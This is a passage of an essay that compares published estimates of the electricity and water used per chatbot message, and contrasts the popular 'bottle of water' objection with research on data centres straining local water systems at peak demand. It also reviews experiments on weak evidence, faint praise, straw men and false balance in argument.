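In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh of electricity and 0.000085 gallons (0.32 mL) of water, less than a thousandth of a bottle (quoted in Willison, 2025). But Wccftech's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT uses one fifteenth of a teaspoon of water* points out that Altman did not explain his method or list what he had counted.

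Together, the two numbers imply just under 1 mL of water per Wh. That rate is normal for on-site cooling and much too low to include the water used by most power stations, which suggests that Altman counted only the cooling water, the smaller part of the total. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed having a real number at last but complained that much was missing from it.

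Google disclosed more. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (August 2025) estimates that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini chatbot uses 0.26 mL of water. Global Footprint Network's *QUESTION re energy consumption of AI for report* (2026) gives the electricity figure for the same prompt as 0.24 Wh and notes that this covers idle machines and the building's overheads as well as the AI chips. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), the water figure includes on-site cooling but not the water used to generate the electricity.

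The word "median" also matters, because Google's total is the number of prompts multiplied by the average, not the median. Half of all prompts use more than the median, but the median doesn't reflect how much more. If 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one very long prompt uses 40 Wh, the median is 0.24 Wh but the average is 0.64 Wh.

A third estimate does not rely on a company's own figures. *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, by the AI research institute Epoch AI, starts from the number of calculations needed to write a reply. It assumes that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, needs 200 billion calculations for each token (about three-quarters of a word) and that a reply is 500 tokens long. Those 100 trillion calculations would keep one of the chips OpenAI probably used busy for about a second at realistic efficiency. A chip and its share of the building's other equipment draw about 1,050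 watts, so the reply uses roughly 0.3 Wh.

Epoch AI meant this estimate to err on the high side for an ordinary question. The estimate rises to about 2.5 Wh if the user pastes in a long magazine article and to almost 40 Wh for 200 pages of text. Epoch AI treats training separately, because a model does not wear out with use and one more message adds nothing to the energy used to train it.

A full estimate also has to include training, and the share per message depends on how many messages people send. In his public log of corrections, Masley reports raising GPT-4's training share from 0.3 to 1 Wh per prompt after concluding that people had used the model much less than he first thought. In a more recent Epoch AI guide, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) includes development and estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh. He adds that AI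 agents, which work through long tasks such as writing software, use substantially more.

Global Footprint Network also reports a 2026 modelling study in the journal Joule with a median of 0.31 Wh and the middle half of its results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The network finds the agreement between all these figures reassuring. They measure slightly different things, since one is a median, one an average, and one a calculation for a model that OpenAI has since replaced. But they would all have to be too low by a factor of several hundred for the Post's 140 Wh to describe an ordinary message.

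### A heavy user's year

Take someone who sends a free chatbot 50 messages every day. Using Ostrovsky's figure, which includes development:

0.6 Wh × 50 messages × 365 days = 10,950 Wh, or about 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year

Epoch AI gives the average American household's electricity use as 10,500 kWh a year, so the chatbot adds about 0.1 percent.

The 2023 paper's rate of 4.2 mL of water per Wh covers both cooling and power generation. At that rate, each 0.6 Wh message uses about 2.5 mL, and the year's 18,250 messages use about 46 litres. Masley, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, puts the average American's freshwater footprint at 422 gallons (about 1,600 litres) a day, including the water used to produce the things people consume. The average American therefore uses as much water in about forty minutes as the heavy user's chatbot messages use in a year.

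The older estimates can go through the same calculation:

| Estimate per message | Electricity in a year | Share of a household's electricity | Water in a year | Share of one person's water footprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 Wh, 2.5 mL (free chatbot, 2026) | 11 kWh | 0.1% | 46 L | 0.008% |
| 4 Wh, 16.9 mL (GPT-3, 2023) | 73 kWh | 0.7% | 308 L | 0.05% |
| 140 Wh, 519 mL (the Post, 2024) | 2,555 kWh | 24% | 9,472 L | 1.6% |

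Even if every message did use a bottle of water, 50 messages a day would add less than 2 percent to an American's water footprint. The claim sounds shocking mainly because few people know how much water they already use. The same article's electricity figure was much more alarming, since it would have added a quarter to a household's electricity use, but hardly anybody repeats it.

The Post's figure of 140 Wh is also implausibly high. Epoch AI reports that people were sending ChatGPT a billion messages a day. At 140 Wh each, those messages would have needed 5.8 gigawatts of continuous power, and the largest power plant in the United States can generate about 7 gigawatts. The Post was describing GPT-4, and many of the messages went to smaller models, but no plausible mix of models would bring the total close to the power OpenAI was using at the time.

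A heavy user's total also depends on what she uses the chatbot for. If she also uploads a 200-page document every day, at Epoch AI's figure of 40 Wh each, that adds 14.6 kWh a year, more than all her ordinary messages. Her total is still about a quarter of one percent of a household's electricity. Someone who runs several coding agents all day could use far more, but these figures don't show how much.

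### Pipes, grids and bills

The strongest version of the objection that someone actually holds comes from Ren's own group. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) say little about individual replies and accept that data centres' annual water use is "relatively modest" nationally. If water efficiency stays at its 2024 level, they expect data centres to take 0.6 to 1.1 percent of the water withdrawn by American public water systems in 2030. Because data centres evaporate about three-quarters of what they take, compared with about 12 percent for other customers, their share of the water consumed would be 4 to 7 percent.

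Han and colleagues are worried about how much water data centres use on the hottest days. Many newer data centres cool themselves with outside air for most of the year and evaporate water only when the air is too warm. This saves water overall but concentrates demand in a few weeks when other people also use more water. A water utility has to build enough pipes, pumps and treatment plants to meet demand on its busiest day. One large data centre in Iowa used 4.3 times as much water in its peak month as in an average month, from which Han and colleagues infer that it used at least 6.45 times the average on its peak day. A Wisconsin data centre asked for up to 700,000 gallons a day although it expected to average about 23,000.

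The United States has about 50,000 separate community water systems, most of them small, and no national reservoir to draw on. In Newton County, Georgia, developers asked for about 6 million gallons a day. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the county's water authority said. Without outside money, the upgrades needed for new industrial demand and other growth could reportedly raise local water rates by 33 percent over two years, compared with the usual increase of about 2 percent a year.

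Han and colleagues estimate that American data centres will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030, compared with New York City's average daily supply of about 1,000 million. The estimate falls to 227 to 604 million if the industry cuts its water use per unit of computing by 10 percent every year. Both estimates are based on peak-use figures from a few sites, because operators seldom disclose them. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) makes the same case about peak demand, but it takes its main numbers from their study, so it adds little independent support.

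Local residents do not always pay. One technology company has pledged up to $400 million for water infrastructure around its data centres in Louisiana, and another agreed to pay $25 million in Leesburg, Virginia. An operator also cannot solve the problem just by avoiding water, because evaporation is an efficient way to cool. Companies report that it can cut a data centre's electricity demand by 25 to 35 percent compared with air cooling, particularly in summer. A town that refuses to supply the water may therefore increase the load on the regional grid on the afternoon when it is most strained. A company could also lower the on-site water use it reports per prompt by using more electricity.

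The evidence on electricity bills is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that found states where demand grew tended to have lower average prices, because utilities could spread their fixed costs over more sales. States with many data centres, such as Virginia, often had smaller price rises than the country as a whole between 2020 and 2025. But wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76 percent in the year to early 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some analysts instead blame faulty forecasts by the grid operator. Nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in Memphis, Tennessee, after xAI installed gas turbines to power its data centre.

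AI still uses only a few percent of American electricity, less than air conditioning, but data centres' power needs have been roughly doubling each year. That growth is a better reason for concern than the per-message figures.

National and global totals need as much care as the bottle figure. Li and colleagues projected that AI would account for 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water *withdrawal* in 2027, most of which power stations take in and soon return. They projected *consumption* of 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about a tenth as much. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) repeats the larger range as AI's "water footprint", a term Li and colleagues normally reserve for consumption, so a reader could easily overestimate AI's water consumption about tenfold.

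### Masley and the reply that he answers the wrong claim

Masley argues against the popular version with comparisons like the heavy user's year. In the 2026 interview, he says an average person would need roughly 200 to 1,000 prompts to raise their emissions and water use by 1 percent, and he compares a whole conversation to a minute of microwave use. He has also put the carbon emissions of a prompt, including training and hardware, at less than 1/150,000 of an average American's daily emissions.

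Masley sometimes overstates how settled the numbers are. In his cheat sheet, *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, he calls them "completely clear and final". Yet in *Replies to criticisms of my posts on ChatGPT & the environment* he says that working out ChatGPT's average energy use is extremely difficult, and his log shows one of his inputs more than tripling. His conclusion holds despite such changes because the margins are so large, and he would do better to say that than to call the numbers final.

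Some of the criticism of Masley's post is beside the point. Belshaw opens *Oh I'm using more energy* by mentioning that Masley runs a Washington group in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Belshaw says he could leave it there, but he goes on to discuss the post. Masley's job may be a reason to check his figures, but it doesn't affect whether they are correct.

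A better reply is that the worry was always about total energy use, not one person's messages. The Decoder's *A single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as a Google search* objects that Altman leaves out how many requests people now make, and that agents and other demanding systems are pushing total energy use up. If that is the real objection, Masley has put a great deal of effort into answering a weak man.

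Masley replies that he chose his question deliberately. In the cheat sheet, he asks whether a person should boycott ChatGPT, or use it less, for the sake of the climate. People do hold the view he is attacking. In *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*, Masley reports hearing from people who wanted to buy chatbot access for large organisations and were turned down because of the environmental impact of individual prompts. Willison quotes the researcher Hannah Ritchie, who stopped worrying after she looked at the data, but suspects that many climate-conscious people feel guilty about using ChatGPT and judge others for it.

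There is a good case for answering the popular version of this objection. The claim that every chatbot message uses up a bottle of water is false, but it is common and affects what people do.

He also answers the claim about totals in the post that Willison quotes. He says that American data centres of all kinds consumed about 0.2 percent of the nation's freshwater in 2023, and that AI's share equalled the water footprints of 25,000 people. He thinks that number could reach 250,000 by 2030. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks AI is using up the country's water. It doesn't answer Han and colleagues' argument, because they accept that the annual total is modest, and a national average doesn't show how strained Newton County's water supply is in August.

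### Whether the strong version is the same objection

The popular argument about chatbot water use and the one made by Han and colleagues support different conclusions, so calling the second a stronger version of the first can mislead. The popular argument is that people should not send a message because of the water it uses. Han and colleagues start from the capacity of local water systems on the hottest days. They recommend that operators report their peak use, help pay for infrastructure, leave host towns enough capacity for future development, and plan their water and electricity use together. They state that they are not arguing for or against building data centres, and they don't ask anyone to send fewer messages.

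A data centre could overload a small town's pumps for a week in summer even if its replies used no water when averaged over the year. If each reply took a bottle of water, a data centre beside a large lake, with its own treatment plant, might still cause no shortage. Someone who accepts everything in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* can consistently use a chatbot all day and vote for a council that makes data centres pay for their pipes.

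There is some truth in the reply that users are responsible for the harm in Newton County because data centres would not exist without them. But the per-message figures already roughly measure each user's share of the total, at least when they include development, and discussing the total instead does not make that share bigger. Harm at a peak is less evenly spread than an average suggests, but a person in Ohio cannot know whether her message will go to a data centre in a town short of water. A regulator can find out, and can refuse a permit or make the operator pay.

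The two arguments once overlapped. In 2023, Li and colleagues suggested that companies should tell users how water-efficient their service was at a given moment, so that those who cared could choose more efficient hours. This was very mild advice about personal use, because it asked people to send messages at different times rather than stop sending them.

Both arguments can also support the vaguer conclusion that AI does too much environmental harm, and for that conclusion the argument about the pipe is the better version of the same objection. As with Dawkins, which argument to answer depends on the conclusion the speaker draws. Someone who says "I don't use ChatGPT because of the water" is making a claim about personal conduct, and a critic who replied with an account of peak capacity in Georgia would be changing the subject. So would a critic who answered "they shouldn't build that data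 centre here" by making the comparison to microwaves.

### The motte and the bailey

People also change the subject in their own defence. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this pattern after the motte-and-bailey castle in his 2005 paper *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*. These castles had a stone tower on a mound, the motte, which was easy to defend but dark and damp. The bailey was the pleasant land around it, which was hard to hold. The defenders withdrew to the tower when attackers pressed, and came back down when the attackers gave up. Shackel compares the bailey to a claim that its supporters want but cannot easily defend, and the motte to a duller claim that they retreat to under criticism.

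Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) helped to popularise the motte-and-bailey idea. It uses the example of the statement that reality is socially constructed. This can be defended as meaning that people see the world through categories they learned from their society, so that a colour one person calls blue may be green to someone raised elsewhere. It can also be read as the more exciting claim that there is no reality apart from what a society believes.

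Someone might post that every chatbot message wastes a bottle of water and, when shown newer figures, reply that data centres are straining local water supplies, which is true. If she repeats the bottle claim the following week, that shows she never gave it up. Switching arguments would not show this by itself, because her critics should want her to replace a bad argument with a better one.

Different people often hold the two claims, and Ren should not have to answer for everyone who repeats the one about the bottle. Shackel later explained on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, that he had meant to describe a doctrine, a body of claims, rather than a fallacy, which needs a single argument. But he thought it fair to criticise several people for a doctrine if they all declare their adherence to it, since some can then assert the bold claims under the cover that others provide. Concern about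 AI and water is hardly a doctrine in that sense, because nobody declares adherence to both the bottle claim and the pipe claim, and Ren has disowned the bottle claim as a description of current systems.

The castle comparison is also imperfect because Shackel's motte is a truth too dull to be worth asserting for its own sake. The shortage of pipes and treatment plants is more important than the claim about the bottle, and people who work on it would be glad to discuss only the shortage.

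Still, the pattern gives a critic a good reason to answer the popular version explicitly, even when a better one is available. Suppose he replies only to the strong version and concedes, correctly, that data centres can overload a town's water system. Because he hasn't mentioned individual messages, a listener who believes that each one uses a bottle of water can take the concession as support. Shackel calls the crudest form of this fallacy "Motte, therefore Bailey". If the critic has already said that an ordinary reply takes a few millilitres, which is no reason to stop using a chatbot, the listener can't take the concession that way.

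A critic who answers only the claim about the bottle risks being accused of attacking a straw man. *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* describes how someone who switches between versions of a theory can use the ambiguity to accuse critics of misrepresenting it. The speaker who posted about the bottle can say she meant data centres all along. The critic can protect himself by quoting her post, answering it, and then taking up data centres as a separate question.

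Defenders of AI can also move from an easily defended claim, that one message uses very little water and electricity, to a more tempting one, that AI's environmental effects are too small to bother with. Masley says in his introduction that his headline, "Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment", is about personal use. A company that quotes his figures to a county water board to support a request for six million gallons a day is using evidence for the first claim to argue for the second.

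## Experiments on what readers infer from the objection they are shown

When a critic answers only the claim that each chatbot message wastes a bottle of water, readers have to guess whether there is a stronger objection. If Paul Grice's theory of conversation is right, many will infer that there isn't. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea, but mostly with university references, elections and pictures of sticks rather than objections.

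### When weak support lowers belief

Around 2010, psychologists at Brown University asked people how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric in 2025. Everyone first read that widespread use of such cars could reduce carbon emissions. Some also read that a bill passed by the Senate offered buyers a $250 tax credit. The credit is a weak reason to expect more electric cars, but people who saw that sentence on its own still rated it as a reason in favour. Yet people who read about the credit before answering gave lower estimates than those who didn't.

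Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman called this the "weak evidence effect" and published five experiments on it in 2011. Brown University (2011) describes two that used real money. Participants chose between a guaranteed $10 and a bet that paid $30 if a predicted outcome happened. Someone who cares only about the average payout should bet if she thinks the outcome is more than one-third likely.

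One of the outcomes was that the Republicans would retake the House of Representatives in 2010. The weak evidence, which New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) quotes, was that the Denver Post had endorsed Ryan Frazier, a Republican in a close race in Colorado. People who saw weak evidence like this were less willing to bet on the Republicans, who did win the House.

Fernbach and his colleagues think that people who hear about one cause imagine how it would produce the outcome and forget about other causes. People who hear about no cause supply their own, which is probably more convincing. If objections work the same way, answering a weak one could be worse for the opposition than not mentioning it. A resident who would have thought of the waiting list for popular books might not think of it, because the councillor has got her thinking about whether people steal library books. Sloman suggested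 that a speaker could undermine an opposing position by emphasising its weakest argument, which would be a weak man argument.

Fernbach told ABC News (2011) that participants in all five experiments had to decide quickly, as people do when shopping. He and Sloman said that jurors, scientists and people buying houses often weigh several pieces of evidence. The effect is therefore more likely to matter for someone scrolling past a post about chatbots than for someone reading a 30,000-word rebuttal of neoreaction.

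Another explanation is that the participants were reasoning well. A commenter in *weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that people should consider why someone reported a piece of evidence as well as what it shows. If the Republicans were heading for a national victory, it would be odd to bring up one newspaper's endorsement in one district.

This explanation fits some of the experiments better than others. In one, people judged whether milk in a fridge would spoil by a certain date, and learning that the power had been off for half an hour made them less willing to bet that it would. Nobody was arguing that the milk would spoil, so nobody was picking the best evidence for that. But the psychologists had chosen to mention the power cut, and participants might have inferred that nothing worse had happened to the fridge.

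### Faint praise

Faint praise is a familiar parallel to the commenter's explanation. A mathematics teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants to study the subject at university, and mentions only that he is punctual and well dressed. These compliments leave the reader thinking worse of the pupil, because the teacher must know whether he is good at mathematics and would surely have said so if he were.

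Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, express this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Let *h* be the claim that the pupil is good at mathematics, and let *n* be the fact that the teacher says nothing about it. The reader's new degree of belief is then:

P(*h* given *n*) = P(*h*) × P(*n* given *h*) ÷ P(*n*)

Belief in *h* falls if the teacher is less likely to stay silent about a good mathematician than about a bad one, and does not change if silence is equally likely in both cases.

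To test this, Harris and colleagues gave 95 undergraduates at Cardiff University the exam results of an invented applicant, James Driver. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether he should get a place to study mathematics, then read a reference and rated him again. There were three groups:

- One group read that he was punctual and always tried to look smart, in a reference from the teacher who had taught him mathematics for two years. His rating fell.
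- Another group read the same compliments from a personal tutor who met him once a term. His rating did not reliably change.
- The last group read detailed praise of his mathematical ability from the teacher, followed by the same compliments. The compliments raised his rating a little further.

The students also estimated how likely the referee was to mention James's ability if James was a good mathematician, and if he was not. Of the 62 students who had read only the weak praise, just four gave estimates that should not have lowered their opinion of him. None of the four lowered it, but they are too few to prove much. Across all 62, the ratings that Bayes' theorem predicted from each student's own estimates correlated with the actual ratings at 0.43. Harris and colleagues call this a good fit, but the predictions account for less than a fifth of the variation in the students' ratings.

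They developed the account four years later in a journal article, *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013), which attributes the fall in belief to an inference from "critical missing evidence". On this view, the compliment itself does no harm. The reader would think just as badly of James, or perhaps slightly worse, if the teacher had sent a blank reference.

The results from the group that read the strong praise first are the most useful for anyone who has to answer a popular objection. Once the teacher had praised James's mathematics, she could mention his punctuality without harming him. Similarly, if the councillor answers the librarian's letter first and then the residents who think nobody will return the books, her audience has no reason to suppose that the residents' objection is the best one available.

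### The Stick Contest

The experiment with James varied who wrote the reference, but every student who read only the weak praise could have marked him down for other reasons. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) designed a simpler game to test whether weak evidence backfires because of what people expect from the person presenting it.

In the game, a judge has to decide whether the average length of five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, is more or less than five inches. The judge cannot see the sticks, but two contestants can, and each shows the judge one stick. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter".

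Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" shows a six-inch stick. Six is above the midpoint, so it looks like evidence for his side. What it is really worth depends on how he chose it. If all lengths are equally likely to begin with, the arithmetic runs roughly as follows:

- He picked at random. The other four sticks should average 5 inches, so all five should average (6 + 4 × 5) ÷ 5 = 5.2 inches.
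- He picked the longest. None of the other four is longer than 6 inches, so they should average about 3.5, and all five should average (6 + 4 × 3.5) ÷ 5 = 4 inches.

A judge who expects contestants to show their best stick should therefore count a six-inch stick against the contestant who shows it. By the same calculation, a stick helps that contestant's case only if it is longer than about 7⅔ inches.

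Barnett and colleagues first showed 723 people an example set of sticks measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and asked which one each contestant would show. About two-thirds expected each contestant to show the strongest stick for their side. Everyone then acted as judge. After seeing a weak stick, such as the six-inch one, people who had expected the strongest evidence rated their belief in that contestant's side at 34.7 on average, on a scale where 50 is neutral. The others averaged 50.1, so the weak stick did not affect them.

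This is good evidence that expectations matter, because Fernbach's explanation does not predict any connection between what people expect a contestant to show and how they react to it. But Barnett and colleagues measured those expectations rather than manipulating them, so the people who expected the strongest stick may also have been more attentive or motivated, although everyone included had passed attention checks. They also fitted several mathematical models to the answers. The model based on expectations did best, but its margin over the main alternative was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

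Some of the third who did not expect the strongest stick may have thought, judging by their written explanations, that a contestant would hold back his best evidence to look less biased. A reader could think the same about a columnist, and so infer nothing from a weak example.

### What a reader should infer from a weak objection

The same reasoning applies to a writer who answers an objection. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a reader gives a 50 percent chance that there is a strong objection to abolishing library fines. She then reads an article by a writer she considers careful, who answers only a weak one. She thinks a careful writer would do this 10 percent of the time if a strong objection existed and 90 percent of the time if none did. Then:

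- a strong objection exists and the writer answers only a weak one: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05
- no strong objection exists and the writer answers only a weak one: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- the chance that a strong objection exists, given the article: 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.45) = 10 percent

Her belief has fallen from 50 to 10 percent, although the article contains nothing about strong objections. Her inference is reasonable, because if writers behave as she assumes, only one in ten such articles will leave out a strong objection. She is misled only when this writer is less careful than she thinks.

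Now suppose the writer explains that he chose this objection because it is the most common one. If he would have chosen it whether or not a stronger one existed, the two rates are equal, so the reader stays at 50 percent and avoids the false inference.

However, that sentence leaves the reader at 50 percent even if the writer has read the librarian's letter and could have told her that a strong objection exists. Some readers will also suspect that a careful writer who knew of a better objection would have mentioned it, even in an article about the common one. To keep them from taking his silence as evidence that there is none, he has to say either that he knows of a better objection or that he hasn't looked for one.

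The calculation also depends heavily on how far the reader trusts the writer. In every case in the table below, the writer answers only a weak objection 90 percent of the time if no strong one exists. The cases differ in how often the reader thinks he would do so if a strong one did exist.

| Reader's view of the writer | Answers only a weak objection when a strong one exists | Reader's belief afterwards that a strong one exists |
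|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 10% |
| Sometimes evasive | 50% | 36% |
| Always picks easy targets | 90% | 50% |

An objection differs from the reference and the sticks because its source usually has a different motive. A teacher writing a reference wants the pupil to do well, so he wants to mention the pupil's strengths. Harris and colleagues expect the faint-praise effect only when the source is well disposed towards its subject and does not lie. They expect no such effect when the source prefers to pass on negative information, because that source would leave out good points anyway. A critic of an objection is usually more like this second kind of source. Readers can discount his silence about the objection's good points if they know he is partisan, but they will take it seriously if they think he is fair-minded. A weak man therefore misleads people most when it comes from somebody with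 a reputation for fairness, which gave Scott Alexander better reason than most political bloggers to explain how he had chosen his opponents.

Fernbach's explanation gives less reason to expect a label to help. If a weak objection lowers belief by taking up the reader's attention, she may keep thinking about it and forget the alternatives even after learning why the writer chose it. Telling her what the alternatives are would then help more.

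### What distortion costs the speaker

Researchers have tested straw men more directly than weak men, and their results are mixed.

Bizer, Kozak and Holterman (2009) asked people to choose between two invented candidates after reading their statements. In some versions, one candidate used a straw man. Participants learned that the election was either in their own state or in a distant one. The straw man made no difference over the whole sample, but it helped the candidate who used it only when the election was in the distant state. People who like to make up their minds quickly also found it more persuasive than people who don't. The straw man seems to work mainly on people who have little reason to read carefully.

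*(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) summarizes that study and several by Jennifer Schumann and her colleagues, who found that people agreed *less* with speakers who distorted an opponent's argument. French readers were particularly unlikely to accept a straw man introduced with *puisque* ("since"), perhaps because the word drew attention to what the speaker was attributing to the opponent.

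Younis then ran three experiments of his own, each with 200 people, and published his predictions beforehand. Participants read six short exchanges about where to give money. In each, Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity, and Speaker B replied with an argument for another. B's argument was always the same, but before making it, B either restated A's position accurately, distorted it, or did not restate it.

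When B distorted A's position, participants rated B about 0.35 points less trustworthy on a seven-point scale than when B said nothing about A's position, and 0.39 points less than when B restated it accurately. They also rated B about 0.7 points less reasonable. But B was no less persuasive. Participants agreed with B about as much in all three conditions and were about as likely to choose B's charity. Younis suggests that they judged B's conduct separately from B's argument.

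These participants had just read what Speaker A said, so unlike most readers, they could compare it with B's version. Somebody who knows Aquinas only through *The God Delusion* cannot make such a comparison. The experiments therefore measure what a speaker loses by distorting a view in front of an informed audience better than they measure how far the distortion misleads an uninformed one.

Speaker B gained no more trust by restating A's position accurately than by ignoring it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett advised critics to begin by restating their target's position so clearly and fairly that the target could find no fault with it, an idea he took from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. This result does not support his advice, but Speaker B never went on to say what was wrong with A's arguments. Younis notes that in earlier research, messages that mentioned opposing arguments without answering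 them did no better than messages that ignored them, while messages that also refuted them were more credible and persuasive. Younis also tested only bystanders, whereas Dennett and Rapoport were thinking mainly of the opponent, who might listen more willingly after hearing his own view stated well.

Charities are a fairly calm subject, but Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, used political exchanges in which a second speaker answered the first with a straw man. Half of the straw men supported the participant's own politics and half opposed them. They conclude that how people rate such an argument is different from whether they can identify the fallacy in it. A reader might recognise a straw man and still rate it well because it supports her politics.

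### How well people know the other side's arguments

A writer who calls an objection common has to be right about what people commonly say. In *The Straw Man Effect*, Michael Yeomans (2022) tested whether Americans knew the common arguments about the health-care law known as Obamacare. He asked supporters and opponents to write the most common arguments on both sides, and paid them for convincing imitations of the side they disagreed with. The method resembles Bryan Caplan's ideological Turing test, with a computer analysis of the texts added.

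Partisans had limited success in imitating their opponents' arguments, and readers had limited success in telling the imitations from the real arguments. People with more political knowledge described their own side better, but not the opposing side.

The imitations also tended to be less extreme than what opponents wrote. People who misdescribe an opponent may be making him milder and vaguer than he is, which would be closer to an accidental iron man than a straw man. Either way, a writer should not rely on his own sense of what most objectors think, even if he follows politics closely. He can quote them or look for a survey. In conversation he can ask, and so can an AI system when it answers one believer's own reasons.

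A poor restatement of an argument can mislead the person who made it as well as the audience. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, disputes the usual assumption that people can't fall for a straw man of their own argument. She imagines a woman in the early 1970s who has quit her job because of sexual harassment, before that term existed. The woman gives her father a confused explanation, and he answers that there are annoying people in every job. Unable to say what is wrong with his version, she accepts it, concludes that her reasons for quitting were bad, and goes back to ask for her job.

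Stevens thinks the same can happen to people who once worked out good reasons for a belief and have since forgotten some of the steps. She didn't test this with an experiment, so it is hard to know how common it is. But many people who repeat a popular objection have forgotten some of their reasons for it. Someone who says that chatbots waste water may have read a good article about local water supplies two years ago and remember only the bottle. If a critic tells her that the bottle was her whole argument, she might believe it.

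### What a reader should infer from a strong objection

A writer who invents a better objection and doesn't say so can mislead readers in the opposite direction. Suppose a reader gives only a 20 percent chance that the residents who oppose the library plan have good reasons. She then reads an article answering the argument that suspending library cards would hurt poor families more than fines do. She assumes that an argument this strong would appear in such an article 90 percent of the time if the residents had good reasons, and 10 percent of the time if they did not. These numbers are illustrative too:

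- the residents have good reasons and a strong version appears: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- they do not and a strong version appears anyway: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- the chance that they have good reasons, given the article: 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08) = about 69 percent

The reader's belief has more than tripled because of an argument that no resident made. If the councillor who wrote the article says that the argument is her own, and she would have thought of it whatever the residents' reasons were, then the reader learns nothing about those reasons from it and stays at 20 percent.

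Her belief might even drop a little, because she could reason that the councillor would have quoted the residents if they had offered anything as good. If she thinks the councillor would have needed to invent an argument 50 percent of the time when the residents had good reasons, and 90 percent of the time when they did not, her belief falls to about 12 percent. The councillor can prevent this by reporting what the residents did say, including the librarian's letter.

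Labelling the argument as her own keeps the reader from forming a false impression of the residents, but it doesn't weaken the argument. The reader may still conclude that suspending cards would be unfair, and so think less of the plan.

No experiment described here tests this second calculation. The participants in the Stick Contest knew that every stick they saw was real, and the students who read about James had no reason to think that the teacher had invented his abilities. It is plausible that readers give a movement credit for arguments its critics supplied. To find out, researchers would need to show people an argument that the movement's supporters never made, with and without telling them this.

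### Giving space to an objection that has failed

When the evidence is so one-sided that even the strongest version of an objection is known to be wrong, a writer who presents that version carefully may create false balance, an effect psychologists have measured.

Derek Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told all his participants how many experts on a panel favoured each side of an issue. Some participants also read comments from two of the experts, one on each side. Those who read the comments saw less agreement among the experts. They also distinguished less clearly between issues on which the panel strongly agreed and issues on which it was divided. When the panel strongly agreed, they were less likely to think the agreement was strong enough to guide government policy.

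The comments had this effect even though participants had been given the full count. A reader who knows that 95 experts take one side and 5 the other learns nothing more about the numbers from a pair of comments. Perhaps two people disagreeing are easier to imagine than a ratio.

In three experiments on climate change, Megan Imundo and David Rapp (2022, *When Fairness Is Flawed*) found that giving both sides equal attention lowered people's estimates of how much scientists agree. A weight-of-evidence statement, which tells readers where most experts stand, reduced this effect. One sentence about consensus is unlikely to remove the effect completely, because Koehler's participants had much the same information in numbers and the comments still influenced them.

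Leaving a bad objection unanswered can be the worst choice, as Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch found in *Effective Strategies for Rebutting Science Denialism in Public Discussions* (2019). In six experiments with 1,773 participants in total, people encountered someone arguing against a scientific finding, for example about vaccination. In some versions nobody replied. In others, an advocate for science corrected the facts or pointed out a misleading technique, such as demanding that a vaccine be perfectly safe when no medical treatment is.

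Attitudes towards vaccination and similar measures suffered most when nobody replied. Correcting the facts helped, and so did exposing the technique, but doing both was no better than doing one. Schmid and Betsch found no sign that replying backfired, even among groups they thought might resist, such as American conservatives. Because the replies limited the damage but did not undo it, Schmid and Betsch advised scientists to refuse a debate if refusing would get it cancelled, and otherwise to take part.

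The findings about false balance and rebuttal are consistent because the experiments made different comparisons. Koehler compared readers who saw a dissenting expert's comments with readers who saw only the count. In Schmid and Betsch's experiments, the audience had already heard the objection, and what varied was whether anybody answered it. So a writer should consider whether his readers have already heard an objection. Most people who might stop using chatbots because of the water have probably heard about the bottle, so Andy Masley can repeat the claim to refute it without spreading it much further. A science teacher who introduces an obscure and ingenious argument for a young Earth is more like the journalist who adds a dissenting expert. She may have good reasons, but she should also tell the class how little support the argument has.

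This gives some empirical support to Ralph Johnson's idea that the more salient an objection is, the greater the obligation to answer it. The support is indirect because none of these researchers varied how well known the objection was.

A refutation can also correct people's factual beliefs without changing their attitudes. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, review research in which fact-checking increased knowledge, but repeated exposure to the falsehoods still moved attitudes in the direction their source intended. One of the studies they cite, by Oscar Barrera and colleagues in 2020, used misleading claims about immigration by the French politician Marine Le Pen. Correct figures improved voters' knowledge but did not reduce their support for her. Someone who learns that the bottle figure is wrong may likewise still dislike chatbots, because she has other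 reasons or because the first impression has stuck.

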